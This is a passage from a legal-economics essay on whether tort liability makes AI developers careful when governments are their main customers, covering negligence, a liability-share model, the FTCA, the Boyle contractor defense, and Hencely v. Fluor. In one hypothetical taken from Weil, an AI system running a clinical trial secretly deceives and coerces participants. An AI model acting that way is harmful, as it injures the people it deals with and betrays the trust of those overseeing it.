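# Can tort liability discipline AI developers whose main customer is the state?

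## How tort liability is meant to make a developer careful, and what a state customer changes

Tort liability is the duty, enforced by private lawsuit, to pay for harm wrongfully caused to someone else. The payment compensates the victim, and the prospect of paying gives a firm a reason to prevent the harm. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are subject to tort law like everyone else. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls it the only existing legal institution that governs AI development in any general way.

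Tort liability is meant to make developers careful by making them pay for the harm they cause, but a state-dependent developer, one that gets most of its revenue from government at any level, may not have to pay. Governments can give a supplier a legal defense by approving its designs, reimburse it for court judgments, shield it from liability by statute, or keep it in business with new contracts after a disaster. Arms makers and vaccine companies have worked with governments on such terms for decades. How strongly tort law still pushes a state-dependent developer to be careful depends on which of these protections it has and how far each one extends.

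### What a victim has to prove

Suppose a public air traffic agency buys a company's AI software and uses it to space aircraft approaching an airport. Two airliners collide, and the families of the dead sue the company. The usual claim is negligence. In *The Case for AI Liability*, the law professor Weil (2025) lists its elements as duty, breach, causation and damages.

Duty is easy to establish, because American law obliges everyone to take reasonable care toward people their activities foreseeably endanger. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that this duty does not come from a contract, so passengers who never dealt with the company can sue it. To prove breach, which is a failure to take that care, the families might show that the company skipped tests in fog that its competitors run, since courts treat a departure from industry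 practice as strong evidence of negligence. Causation is harder to prove. The families must show that the missing tests would have exposed the fault, and that the company would then have repaired the software or held it back. Ramakrishnan points out that judges often relax this burden once a plaintiff has shown serious carelessness. Damages are the families' loss measured in money, and a court may add punitive damages if the company acted with malice or recklessness.

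Under strict liability a defendant pays even if it took all due care. Only part of American product liability law is strict in this sense, although all of it goes by that name. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes manufacturing defects, where an item departs from its blueprint (a soda bottle with a hairline crack), from design defects, where the blueprint itself is unreasonably dangerous, and from failures to warn. Liability for manufacturing defects is strict. For design defects, most courts weigh the risks of the design against its usefulness, which is close to a negligence test. If approach software works as written but still steers aircraft toward each other, any defect it has is a design defect.

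Whether software is a "product" remains unsettled, although a federal court in Florida held in 2025 that a chatbot was one. Product liability also attaches only to things a firm sells or distributes. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that hands a model to a government for classified safety testing without proper security, and a foreign adversary intercepts it. People harmed by the stolen model would therefore have to sue in negligence.

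### The arithmetic of care

The economist Steven Shavell gave the deterrence theory of liability much of its modern form in the 1980s. Its core is a comparison of costs. A precaution is worth taking, from society's point of view, if its cost B is less than the harm it can be expected to prevent, which is the fall in the probability of an accident, Δp, times the size of the harm, H:

B < Δp × H

A firm that must pay for all the harm it causes makes the same comparison on its own account, and needs no regulator to tell it which precautions to buy. A firm that expects to pay for only part of the harm makes a different one. Call that part its liability share, s. It takes the precaution only if

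B < s × Δp × H

The liability share breaks down into three factors:

s = q × d × (1 − r)

Here q is the chance that a victim can sue and prove the case, d is the chance that no defense or immunity then defeats it, and r is the share of the bill that the government reimburses. The formula is an illustration based on Shavell's theory, and nobody has measured its terms for an AI company. It separates several kinds of protection that are otherwise easily confused.

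Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and cuts the yearly chance of a $2 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. It prevents $20 million of expected harm a year, so the developer ought to buy it, but will do so only if s exceeds 0.5. If q, d and r are all one half, s is 0.125. The precaution then saves the developer only $2.5 million in expected liability, so the developer won't buy it.

| Situation | q | d | r | s | Saving the developer sees | Buys the precaution? |
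|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | $20 million | Yes |
| All three at one half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | $2.5 million | No |
| Same, with every defense abolished | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | $5 million | No |
| Mild obstacles of each kind | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.512 | $10.24 million | Barely |

Because the factors multiply, several modest protections can shield a developer as much as one large one. A reform that removes a single obstacle may also change nothing. In the third row, for example, the developer has no legal defenses left and still does not take precautions.

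A state customer can change all three terms. Secrecy lowers q. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its accident report from the widows of three civilians killed in a military aircraft crash, who were suing the government. The government contractor defense lowers d by protecting a supplier whose product followed a design the federal government approved. Indemnification raises r because the government promises to cover the supplier's liability.

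This comparison is exact under strict liability, but negligence complicates it. A court might hold a firm that skipped the precaution liable for every accident that followed, including those the precaution would not have prevented, while a careful firm would owe nothing. The developer would then compare the precaution's $10 million cost with s times the full $40 million of expected harm, and would take the precaution once s exceeded 0.25. This extra incentive disappears if victims must prove that the precaution would have prevented their own accident. Actual courts fall somewhere in between. A developer with a liability share of 0.125 would not take the precaution in either case.

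The model also leaves out reputation, which may be a serious omission. Ramakrishnan quotes the law professor Brian Fitzpatrick, who surveyed the evidence and reported that several studies found the reputational damage from lawsuits deters companies more than the money they lose. How much this matters for a state supplier depends on whether the officials who renew its contracts care about the same things as the public.

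No firm, whether a private or public supplier, can pay more than it has, which further limits how careful liability can make it. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article. A firm with too few assets to pay the damages it may owe does not count the excess as its own loss. If the developer in the example is worth $500 million, then even with no defenses and no reimbursement, the precaution saves it only 1 percent of $500 million, or $5 million, which is too little to justify buying it.

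Ramakrishnan uses larger figures, closer to what people fear from advanced AI. A firm worth $5 billion could cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion. A basic safety regime for $10 million lowers the risk from 2 percent to 1 percent, and a better one for $50 million lowers it to 0.5 percent. Under strict liability, the firm would buy the basic regime, which cuts its own expected losses by $50 million. It would not buy the better one, which would cost another $40 million and cut those losses by only $25 million more, even though the extra safety is worth $1 billion to everyone else. This is one reason Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability for catastrophic risks. A firm that can escape liability altogether by proving reasonable care has something to gain from the better regime, even when the damages would far exceed its assets.

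Insurance could increase the damages a firm can pay, and the insurer can charge more for bad practice. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, though exclusions are spreading, and it treats catastrophic risks as a separate problem. A firm that already expects a judgment to bankrupt it has little left to lose, and Ramakrishnan warns that it may gamble on racing ahead to earn enough to survive. Insolvency is also less of a threat if the government will rescue an essential supplier, although Ramakrishnan adds that directors and officers stand to lose money and reputation if the firm fails, even where they expect a bailout.

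### When the customer is a government

Developers face pressure from their customers as well as from lawsuits. Customers want safe products for their own sake, and Weil observes that users who suffer harm can demand compensation or switch to a competitor. Outsiders lack that leverage. But a private customer that injures outsiders can expect them to sue, so it has reason to demand testing, warranties and a share of the damages from its supplier. If a private airport operator had bought the approach software, the families could sue the operator, which would then seek a share of the damages from the developer. The developer would bear some of the cost of the accident even if nobody sued it directly.

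This indirect route narrows when the customer is a government, because under sovereign immunity a government can be sued only where it has consented. The United States gave general but limited consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA) of 1946, which lets people sue it for the negligence of federal employees where a private person would be liable under local law. The act's many exceptions include claims based on "discretionary functions", which are choices that involve policy judgment, claims arising from combatant activities in wartime, and claims that arise in a foreign country. A judge hears the case without a jury and cannot award punitive damages. The Supreme Court held in *Laird v. Nelms* (1972) that the act does not allow strict liability. Each US state has its own rules on suits against itself, many with caps on damages.

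So the families suing the air traffic agency might well recover if a controller ignored a warning on the screen. They would find it much harder to challenge the agency's decision to buy the software, or to buy it after so little testing. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), victims of a fire aboard a Boeing 707 argued that federal officials had certified the aircraft without inspecting it properly. The Supreme Court treated the officials' choice to rely on spot checks as a protected exercise of discretion. An agency buying AI makes the same kind of judgment about how much checking is enough.

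Even when an FTCA claim succeeds, the agency that chose the product seldom pays from its own budget, because most awards come from the Judgment Fund, a standing Treasury appropriation. The FTCA makes the United States liable for the negligence of federal employees, but not for that of contractors. A contractor does not acquire the government's immunity merely by signing a contract.

Soldiers have less legal recourse than civilians. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court held that service members cannot sue the government under the FTCA for injuries incident to their service. The rule still bars suits for medical malpractice, though Congress has since created an administrative process for those claims. In *Stencel Aero Engineering v. United States* (1977), the Court also barred a manufacturer sued by an injured pilot from recovering from the government what it might have to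 pay him. A soldier hurt by a faulty autonomous vehicle therefore has one likely defendant, the company that built it, which increases the chance of a suit and makes the company's own defenses very important.

Governments still have reasons to care about safety. An army that loses soldiers to its own equipment loses fighting strength, pays disability benefits, and has to explain itself to Congress. Public agencies can also write stricter test requirements into a contract than most private buyers would. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, argues more generally that officials respond more to political incentives than to economic ones, so liability would do little to sway them even if governments waived their immunity. Political pressure is strong when the victims are voters, or soldiers with families at home, but weak when they are civilians in a foreign war, suspects whom a computer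 has wrongly matched to a crime, or people accused of cheating on a benefit claim. State use of AI puts many people in this second group at risk, and the developer's own liability is then most of the remaining pressure to keep them safe.

### Which developers depend on the state

Palantir, which sells armies, police forces, hospitals and companies software for combining and analyzing data, is the best-documented case, and governments now provide almost exactly half of its revenue. Its commercial revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $1.168 billion out of $2.313 billion, according to 金融界's *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会* (2026), an account of the company's earnings call, which leaves about 49.5 percent from governments. The growth rates in the same account imply that the government share was between 53 and 54 percent a year earlier.

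The shift is mostly American. *Palantir's US commercial revenue tops government for the first time* (Dina, 2026) reports $984 million in revenue from US companies and $953 million from US government customers. In the same quarter of 2025, the government was still ahead, with $486 million to $397 million, according to Constellation Research's *Palantir US commercial revenue jumps 121% in Q3, ups outlook*. Palantir's US government revenue nearly doubled over that year, but its US commercial revenue grew faster.

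Anduril is a clearer example of a state-dependent developer. It makes autonomous aircraft, underwater vehicles and surveillance towers, which have few possible buyers outside armed forces and border agencies. The frontier laboratories, the handful of companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, depend much less on the state. OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their revenue from businesses and individual subscribers, and Google also has its advertising revenue.

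These revenue shares are a limited guide to incentives, because the liability share depends on the particular sale rather than on the company. A laboratory that earns 2 percent of its revenue from a defense ministry may have the same defenses on that work as Anduril. But a large commercial business gives the laboratory assets that a plaintiff could collect and private customers that a scandal could drive away. If the laboratory sells one model to everybody, it also has a reason to fix faults that a government buyer would have tolerated. That reason weakens once the laboratory builds a separate version for the state.

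### The dispute over liability for AI

Scholars disagree about how much to expect of tort law even when the customer is private. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, observes that developers collect the gains from powerful systems while outsiders bear much of the risk. Liability corrects this directly. It also leaves the choice of precautions to the firms, which understand their systems better than any agency does, and rewards them for inventing safeguards that no rulebook yet contains. Weil favors strict liability because courts in negligence cases ask narrow questions. After a road accident, they ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth making in so heavy a car. Weil expects them to ask whether an AI developer followed established safety practice, but not whether it should have built the system.

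Ramakrishnan thinks this underestimates negligence. Courts can find that the decision to release a product was itself careless. In 2014, for example, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty by marketing a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In Ramakrishnan's view, a developer that defended itself by saying that nobody could have made its model safe would expose itself to punitive damages.

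Some disasters would be too large for any firm to pay for, so Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages for the risk beforehand, in "near-miss" cases where a system does limited harm but could easily have done far worse. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial secretly deceives and coerces people into taking part. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, $10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each victim would then receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

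Current law falls well short of this. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and an award of 200 times the actual loss would face the constitutional limits that courts place on high multiples. Weil concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that no precedent exists for basing such damages on harm that never happened. The scheme also works only if a smaller, visible failure comes before the catastrophe, because courts need an earlier case in which to award damages for the risk.

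Having the state as a customer makes a low liability share harder to correct. In theory, courts can correct it with a multiplier. A developer that pays for one eighth of the harm it causes faces the right incentive if courts charge it eight times the harm. For the $2 billion accident, the award would be $16 billion, and the developer would pay $8 billion after half was reimbursed. Palantir, which by Dina's account held $10.4 billion in cash and Treasury securities at the end of September 2026, could pay that, but very few start-ups could. The multiplier also helps only while the outcome of a suit is uncertain. If a supplier knows its defense will succeed, its d is zero, and no multiplier can raise the damages it expects to pay.

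Ramakrishnan's objection to relying on tort law goes beyond the size of the damages. A firm that tests its product for dangers creates documents that a plaintiff's lawyer can use to prove that the product caused the injury and that the firm knew of the risk, so it may be cheaper not to test. Makers of toxic chemicals have long faced this temptation, but regulators can compel them to test. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable regime for AI, where most of the people able to discover the risks work for the companies that would be sued. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is inadequate and in some respects perverse, calls for regulation in advance, under which public bodies or independent experts check that developers investigate, and suggests extra damages for firms that failed to do so.

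Sharkey takes a more favorable view of how lawsuits affect information. Suits over prescription drugs have revealed dangers that the Food and Drug Administration missed, and the threat of suits keeps manufacturers monitoring their products after approval. Both effects are probably real, since litigation exposes what a firm already knows and may discourage it from learning more. A formal model by Chen and Hua in the *Economic Journal* partly supports each side. In the model, liability set above the actual harm can improve a developer's choices about ordinary risks, while regulation can better limit extreme ones.

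A government customer could provide part of what Ramakrishnan asks for. It can refuse to buy until the developer runs the tests and hands over the results, and it can hire people competent to interpret them. But once officials have examined and accepted a design, the developer may no longer be liable for it in court.

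## Boyle v. United Technologies and designs the government approved

On April 27, 1983, a Marine Corps CH-53D helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. Its copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but could not get out, and drowned. His father sued Sikorsky, the division of United Technologies that had built the helicopter, under Virginia tort law. He argued that Sikorsky had caused the crash by botching a repair to the automatic flight controls, and that it had badly designed the copilot's emergency exit. The hatch opened outward, so water pressure held it shut once the helicopter was underwater, and other equipment obstructed the handle. A jury awarded him $725,000 without specifying which argument it had accepted.

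A federal appeals court overturned the award. It found no proof that Sikorsky's repair, rather than the Navy's own work, had caused the malfunction, and it held that a "military contractor defense" protected Sikorsky from liability for the hatch's design. In 1988 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed, by five votes to four, that federal law contains such a defense, but gave it a new justification. It sent the case back for the appeals court to clarify whether any reasonable jury could have found against Sikorsky under the new rule.

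### Scalia's argument

Congress had never enacted a defense for contractors, so Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the opinion, had to derive one from existing law. Federal law usually displaces a US state's tort law only where Congress has clearly provided for it or where the two directly conflict. Scalia relied on an exception for a few areas of "uniquely federal interests", where judges may replace state law with federal rules they make themselves. These areas include the government's rights and duties under its contracts and the personal liability of federal officials for official acts. Scalia thought a suit against a helicopter maker was close enough to both, though it belonged to neither. He reasoned that a contractor facing liability for a design the government wants will either refuse to build it or raise its price, and both affect the government directly.

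A federal interest displaces state law only if the two significantly conflict. Scalia gave the example of a government order for an air conditioner that specifies only its cooling capacity. A state-law duty to add a safety feature creates no conflict, because the manufacturer can satisfy both the contract and the duty. Sikorsky could not satisfy both, because its contract required the hatch in the drawings and Virginia law, as the family read it, required a different one. Yet even a direct contradiction may not be enough. In Scalia's second example, a procurement officer orders stock helicopters by model number, and their hatches happen to open outward. The government has no real interest in that feature.

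Scalia therefore needed a principle to distinguish the custom hatch from the stock one. The appeals court had used the Feres rule, which bars service members from suing the government. Scalia rejected it because it would protect the maker of the stock helicopter whenever the victim was a soldier, but would not protect the maker of a fighter engine if civilians sued over its noise.

Scalia turned to the FTCA's discretionary-function exception, which keeps the government immune "whether or not the discretion involved be abused." In *Berkovitz v. United States*, also decided in 1988, the Court had held that the exception applies only if no statute or regulation dictated what the official did and the decision rested on social, economic or political policy. Scalia wrote that choosing a design for military equipment qualifies because it can mean trading safety against combat effectiveness. Suits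 against contractors would let juries second-guess that choice, and contractors would charge the government more to cover their losses. He saw little sense in protecting the government's judgment when it builds a helicopter itself but not when it pays a contractor to build one.

Under the resulting test, a supplier is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

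### The dissents

Justice William Brennan, joined by Justices Marshall and Blackmun, objected that the approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an official who lacked the expertise to notice the defect. He also read the rule to cover the Postal Service's mail cars and the elevators in government buildings, and said it would have applied to children on the beach had the helicopter crashed there. Contractors had lobbied Congress for protection for years, but Congress had passed none of their bills. If the helicopter had crashed three miles farther out, a federal statute on deaths at sea would have given the family a right to sue, which makes it hard to argue that such suits offend federal policy. Scalia answered in a footnote that the defense might apply under that statute too.

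Brennan's most damaging point is that before the FTCA, when the government was immune from all tort suits, no court had thought its contractors needed matching protection for discretionary choices. Reason Foundation's *Government Contractor Immunity* likewise objects that it is strange to find a new immunity for private companies in a law that only preserved part of the government's old one. At oral argument, Sikorsky's own lawyer declined to rely on the act's discretionary function exception when the justices offered it to him, and the government's lawyer did much the same.

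In a separate, shorter dissent, Justice John Paul Stevens thought it was Congress's job to weigh the efficiency of a huge procurement program against the rights of injured people.

Scholars still disagree about whether the result in *Boyle* can be justified on other grounds. Clark (2017) argues in *Boyle as Constitutional Preemption* that it can, because the executive buys specialized equipment under constitutional and statutory powers, so the defense doesn't depend on judge-made law. Rubenstein argues in *Supremacy, Inc* that the constitutional rule of federal supremacy was meant for conflicts between governments, and would therefore overrule the precedents that let federal contracts displace state law.

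### Does the government pay in the end?

Scalia's claim about prices is partly independent of the FTCA. If contractors "substantially if not totally" pass the cost of judgments on to the government, suing them looks like an indirect way of suing the Treasury. Scalia cited no evidence for the claim. Brennan replied that if it were true, the threat of a lawsuit should have little effect on contractors' behavior, so they would hardly need protection from lawsuits.

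Neither argument accounts for the difference between a price agreed in advance and a bill paid afterward. In the earlier example, a $10 million precaution halves $40 million of expected harm. A fully liable developer must add $40 million to the price of a one-year contract to cover its expected accidents. If it takes the precaution, it needs to add only $30 million, with $10 million for the precaution and $20 million for the remaining accidents. A bidder that takes the precaution can therefore undercut one that doesn't, and a supplier that has already signed at a fixed price keeps whatever it saves by preventing accidents. The government pays for the liability in both cases, but the developer still has a reason to be careful. That reason disappears if the government reimburses the actual judgments, but the contract causes that problem, and a new legal defense does not solve it.

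Liability might even save the government money. When a helicopter sinks, the government loses the aircraft and the trained crew, so Brennan saw no basis for assuming that lawsuits that prevent accidents would leave it worse off overall.

The defense also does not reduce the cost of the accident itself. Ronald Cass and Clayton Gillette made this point in a 1991 article that treated the defense as a way of allocating public risk by contract. *Post-Katrina Reconstruction Liability* (Schooner and Siuda-Pfeffer, 2006) quotes a passage in which they say the immediate effect is to leave the full cost with injured people who could otherwise have shifted it to the contractor.

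Law and economics offers two tests for deciding who should bear a loss: who could have avoided it at the lowest cost, and who can best foresee it, insure against it and absorb it. Schooner and Siuda-Pfeffer applied both to a bill that would have given contractors a version of the Boyle defense for cleanup work after Hurricane Katrina. If a demolition crew destroys the wrong house because its instructions were ambiguous, the crew could have asked for clarification and the agency could have written clearer instructions, but the homeowner could have done nothing to prevent the mistake. The copilot in Boyle was in much the same position as the homeowner, since Sikorsky could have tested the hatch under water and insured against a mistake, and the Navy could have tested it too. These tests leave room for argument about whether the contractor or the government should pay, but they almost never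 assign the loss to the victim.

The deterrence argument supports the defense where the government knowingly chose the danger. In *Sanner v. Ford Motor Co.* (1976), a New Jersey case, a passenger thrown from an Army vehicle sued Ford for leaving out seat belts. Ford had offered a design with belts, but the Army rejected it because belts could slow a soldier's escape under fire and worsen injuries in a rollover. Making Ford pay would not have put belts in the vehicle, because the choice was the Army's. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, similarly suggests that tort law may have no useful role where the government specifically asked for the feature, but may have one where a contractor's manufacturing was sloppy.

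### What counts as approval

Scalia wrote that the approval and conformity conditions ensure that a government officer, and not merely the contractor, considered the feature in question. Lower courts have had to decide how much consideration is required. In *Carley v. Wheeled Coach* (1993), a case about an ambulance, a federal appeals court held that it is enough for the government to approve specifications the contractor drew up. But in *Trevino v. General Dynamics* (1989), which arose from the deaths of Navy divers in a submarine's diving chamber, the court refused to treat a government employee's signature on the approval line as proof that the government had exercised its discretion. Lawyers who advise contractors now tell them to record the "give and take" with officials over each design change.

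Courts also differ on whether approval covers a whole project or one feature at a time. Some courts have extended the defense to services, and the Congressional Research Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors* contrasts two appeals court decisions in that area. In *Hudgens* (2003), a company maintained Army helicopters according to Army procedures. The procedures left out an industry-recommended inspection that would probably have caught a failing tail fin. The court looked at the procedures as a whole and protected the company. In a 2010 case about the levee failures during Katrina, a different court examined only the specifications for the work that had allegedly caused the damage. It held that precise instructions for one part of a large project do not protect the contractor from liability for the rest.

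Off-the-shelf products remain outside the defense in principle, as in Scalia's example of the stock helicopter. Whether the defense covers custom products for civilian agencies depends on where the victim sues. Walsh, Sacilotto and colleagues (2026) report in *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors, Part 1* that three federal appeals courts, the Third, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have applied Boyle to civilian contracts, while the Ninth has generally confined it to military equipment. Brennan's prediction about the Postal Service came true within ten years, when trial courts allowed the defense for the makers of its keyboards and letter-sorting machines.

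Courts have disagreed about whether the defense covers manufacturing defects, even though the conformity condition requires a product to match its specifications and a faulty copy of a sound design does not. One federal court protected the maker of a missile that killed six Marines in Kuwait, whose families alleged a manufacturing defect, reasoning that the government was too deeply involved in the production process to be separated from it. In a 2013 case about a machine gun, another court refused the defense, holding that a manufacturing error is not a policy decision.

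Victims can also argue that the supplier should have warned users. The Washington Legal Foundation (2017) reported that every federal appeals court to consider the question had extended the *Boyle* defense to such claims, though on different terms. Under *Tate v. Boeing Helicopters* (1995), the defense applies only if the government used its discretion to approve the warnings, the supplier gave the approved warnings, and the supplier told the government of any dangers that it alone knew about. The Second Circuit had set a stricter test in asbestos litigation in 1990, asking whether the government had dictated the warnings. A supplier would have trouble passing that test if the government had not restricted what warnings it could give.

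Government approval is even harder to establish for modern weapons software. *Has the law of products liability kept up with current military contractor practice?* (Skubisz-Gonzalez, 2025) examines the Army's mixed-reality combat headset. Microsoft won the program, worth up to $21.88 billion, in 2018, and Anduril took it over in April 2025. In 2022, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the Army would judge the headset by whether soldiers accepted it but had never defined how to measure acceptance. Skubisz-Gonzalez doubts that such a contract contains reasonably precise specifications and asks whether anyone could have written them for technology this new.

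### What the supplier does not know

Scalia added the warning condition because, without it, a supplier that discovered a danger would do better to hide it. Telling the government could disrupt the contract, while staying silent would create no liability. But the condition covers only dangers the supplier actually knows about. According to a paper from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), this "actual knowledge" standard differs from the ordinary rule, which also covers what a company should have known.

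This gives a supplier a reason not to test. Once the Navy has approved the drawings, a company that tests the hatch under water and finds that it jams must either report the problem and risk the contract or say nothing and lose the defense. A company that never runs the test has nothing to report and keeps the defense. Under ordinary negligence law, skipping an obvious test would count against the company in court. An approved supplier has less to fear from skipping it, so Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages testing is more serious here.

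The family had proposed a stricter rule, which the Eleventh Circuit had adopted in *Shaw v. Grumman Aerospace* (1985). A contractor that took a substantial part in the design would be protected only if it had warned the government of the risks, told it of any safer alternatives it reasonably knew about, and received clear authorization to go ahead. Scalia conceded that this might be "a perfectly reasonable tort rule" but rejected it. He wrote that the government may have made a policy choice no matter who drew up the design, and that the rule would discourage contractors from helping with design by exposing them to liability unless they found every defect.

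That reply is partly persuasive, because the military wants its suppliers' engineers involved. But it doesn't answer Brennan's objection that a company can keep the defense even when a defect is blatant, as long as the company missed it. Strict courts reduce this problem by requiring that an official actually considered the feature that failed, but an official can study a hatch closely without learning that it jams under water. If the contract requires the supplier to test the hatch under water, the supplier can't remain ignorant of the defect without breaching the contract.

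### An image classifier built to an accuracy target

No court has applied Boyle to a machine-learning system, but a hypothetical case can show the difficulties of doing so. The Army buys an image classifier, software that sorts pictures into categories, to check camera feeds for people before live firing at a training range in the United States. The contract requires the classifier to detect at least 99 percent of the people in the Army's test images. It doesn't specify the training data or the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the classifier responds to a picture. The developer used few winter scenes in training. One January, the classifier misses a surveyor in a white jacket, and a shell kills her. Her family sues the developer for negligent design.

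The Army's test set has 10,000 images of people, only 50 of them in snow. The classifier missed 30 of those 50 and 50 of the other 9,950. It passed because it detected 99.2 percent of the people overall, despite missing 60 percent of those in snow.

The developer will argue that no classifier is perfect, and that by accepting 99 percent the Army decided how many misses to tolerate on the range in return for fewer false alarms. But the Army never decided which people the system could miss. A version trained on more winter scenes would also have met the target, so the developer could have satisfied both the contract and the duty of care. The classifier therefore resembles Scalia's air conditioner, and the defense should fail. The Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Hencely v. Fluor* also helps the family since, as Walsh and colleagues read it, Boyle protects a contractor only where the government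 directed the very thing the plaintiff challenges.

A different contract could change the answer. If the Army had supplied the training images and required the developer to use no others, the missing snow scenes would be the Army's omission, much like the missing inspection in *Hudgens*. Or the Army might have set a separate limit for snow, allowing the classifier to miss 5 percent of people there because a more sensitive setting would halt training on the range every time a deer crossed it. An official who accepted that figure would have made the kind of trade-off that *Boyle* protects, and the defense would probably cover a classifier that met it.

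The hardest case is a contract that fixes the weights. The Army tests one version, records a digital fingerprint of the file and forbids any change. No specification could be more precise, because the weights determine the response to every possible image. But engineers cannot tell from the weights that the system will overlook a white jacket, so the official who approved them never considered that behavior. A court that looked only for precision would still protect the developer. Scalia, however, required precision so that an officer would have considered the feature, and a court that followed this reasoning would deny protection. The second reading is better, because otherwise a developer could obtain immunity for faults nobody knew about by having the Army approve the file. Even on the first reading, protection would end once the developer installed an update that the Army had not approved.

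Now suppose that range staff notice the problem before the accident, the developer confirms it in writing, and the Army keeps using the classifier. Courts have treated similar conduct as approval. In *Dowd v. Textron* (1986), the Fourth Circuit relied on the Army's long experience with a helicopter rotor system and its decision to go on using it. In *Lewis v. Babcock Industries* (1993), the Second Circuit held that the government approves a design when it reorders a product knowing of the relevant defect. For software sold by subscription, each annual renewal could count as a reorder. The argument for approval is weaker if a range crew just leaves the system switched on, because nobody with authority over the design has made a decision. It is also weaker if the developer's report is vague, because an official who reads that performance "may vary in winter" does not know that the system misses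 three people in five.

Each answer changes d, the chance that no defense defeats the claim. The table assumes that q is 0.8, r is 0.2, and more winter images would cost the developer $1 million and prevent $2 million of expected harm. The values of d are rough guesses at what a court would do.

| Situation | d | s | Saving the developer sees | Buys the winter images? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract sets only the overall target | 0.9 | 0.576 | $1.15 million | Yes |
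| Army fixes the weights, and the law is unclear | 0.5 | 0.32 | $0.64 million | No |
| Army sets a separate limit for snow, and the classifier meets it | 0.1 | 0.064 | $0.13 million | No |
| Army renews after a full written report of the error | 0.2 | 0.128 | $0.26 million | No |
| Developer knows of the error and hides it | 1 | 0.64 | $1.28 million | Yes |

With these figures, the developer buys the images only if d is above about 0.78. A defense with a one-in-four chance of success is enough to prevent the purchase, so uncertainty about the law can weaken the incentive almost as much as immunity does. Where the Army set its own limit for snow, this may be no loss, because the Army weighed the danger and can pay for a better classifier if it wants one. The renewal is more troubling. By reporting the error, the developer meets the warning condition and gives the Army a chance to stop using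 the system. But once the Army has renewed, liability gives the developer little reason to fix the fault unless the Army pays for the repair or threatens to take its business elsewhere.

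## Fluor at Bagram and GEO in Colorado, and conduct the government did not order

The Boyle defense protects a supplier when officials approved the design that caused the harm. But contractors also do many things that no official considered, and in 2026 the Supreme Court decided two cases about such conduct. A soldier wounded by a suicide bomber in Afghanistan had sued Fluor, and immigrants who had cleaned a private detention center in Colorado without pay had sued GEO. Both contractors argued that working for the federal government protected them.

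### The bombing at Bagram

On Veterans Day 2016, Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist, saw an Afghan worker walking toward a 5K race at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. When Hencely tried to question him, the man detonated a suicide vest. The explosion killed five people, wounded 17, and left Hencely permanently disabled with a fractured skull and brain injuries. The Army concluded that he had probably prevented a far greater tragedy.

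The bomber, Ahmad Nayeb, was a Taliban operative who worked in a vehicle yard for a subcontractor of Fluor, a logistics company. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the military required contractors to hire as many Afghans as possible under a policy called "Afghan First". Officials interviewed Nayeb, learned that he had once been involved with the Taliban, and approved him anyway. Fluor was then responsible for supervising him. Base rules required the company to escort workers with his type of badge everywhere except at their work sites, and to keep them in constant view.

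Army investigators found Fluor primarily responsible for the attack. Its supervisors were unclear about which of them was in charge of Nayeb. He slept on the job and left his work area without permission, but Fluor kept him on. He checked out tools he did not need and used them to build the bomb on the base. Fluor relied on a sign-out system run by another Afghan employee instead of escorting him out after his shift. On the day of the attack, nobody noticed for nearly an hour that Nayeb was missing.

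Sovereign immunity prevented Hencely from suing the Army, so he sued Fluor for negligence under the law of South Carolina, where two of its subsidiaries are located. The district court ruled for Fluor before trial, and the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, agreed. Both courts held that federal law displaced Hencely's claims because the claims arose from combatant activities in wartime, and neither found that Fluor had been careful.

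### Battlefield preemption

That rule grew out of the FTCA's combatant-activities exception, which keeps the government immune from claims arising from the military's wartime combatant activities. The exception does not mention contractors, and the act excludes them from its definition of a federal agency. In *Saleh v. Titan Corporation* (2009), the D.C. Circuit nevertheless extended the policy behind the exception to two contractors, Titan, which had supplied interpreters, and CACI, which had supplied interrogators. Iraqis had sued both companies over abuse at Abu Ghraib, a U.S. military prison near Baghdad.

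Judge Laurence Silberman followed the method of *Boyle*, which had used another FTCA exception to find a conflict between federal interests and state law. The conflict in *Boyle* was only over the direction in which a hatch opened, but Silberman saw a much broader one. Tort law aims to deter risk-taking, compensate victims and punish wrongdoers, and he thought none of these aims belonged in combat, where taking risks is the rule. He also expected lawsuits to force soldiers into depositions and lead contractors and the military to blame each other. He concluded that state tort law, whatever it requires, conflicts with federal policy on the battlefield. His "battle-field preemption" covered any service contractor integrated into combatant activities over which the military kept command authority.

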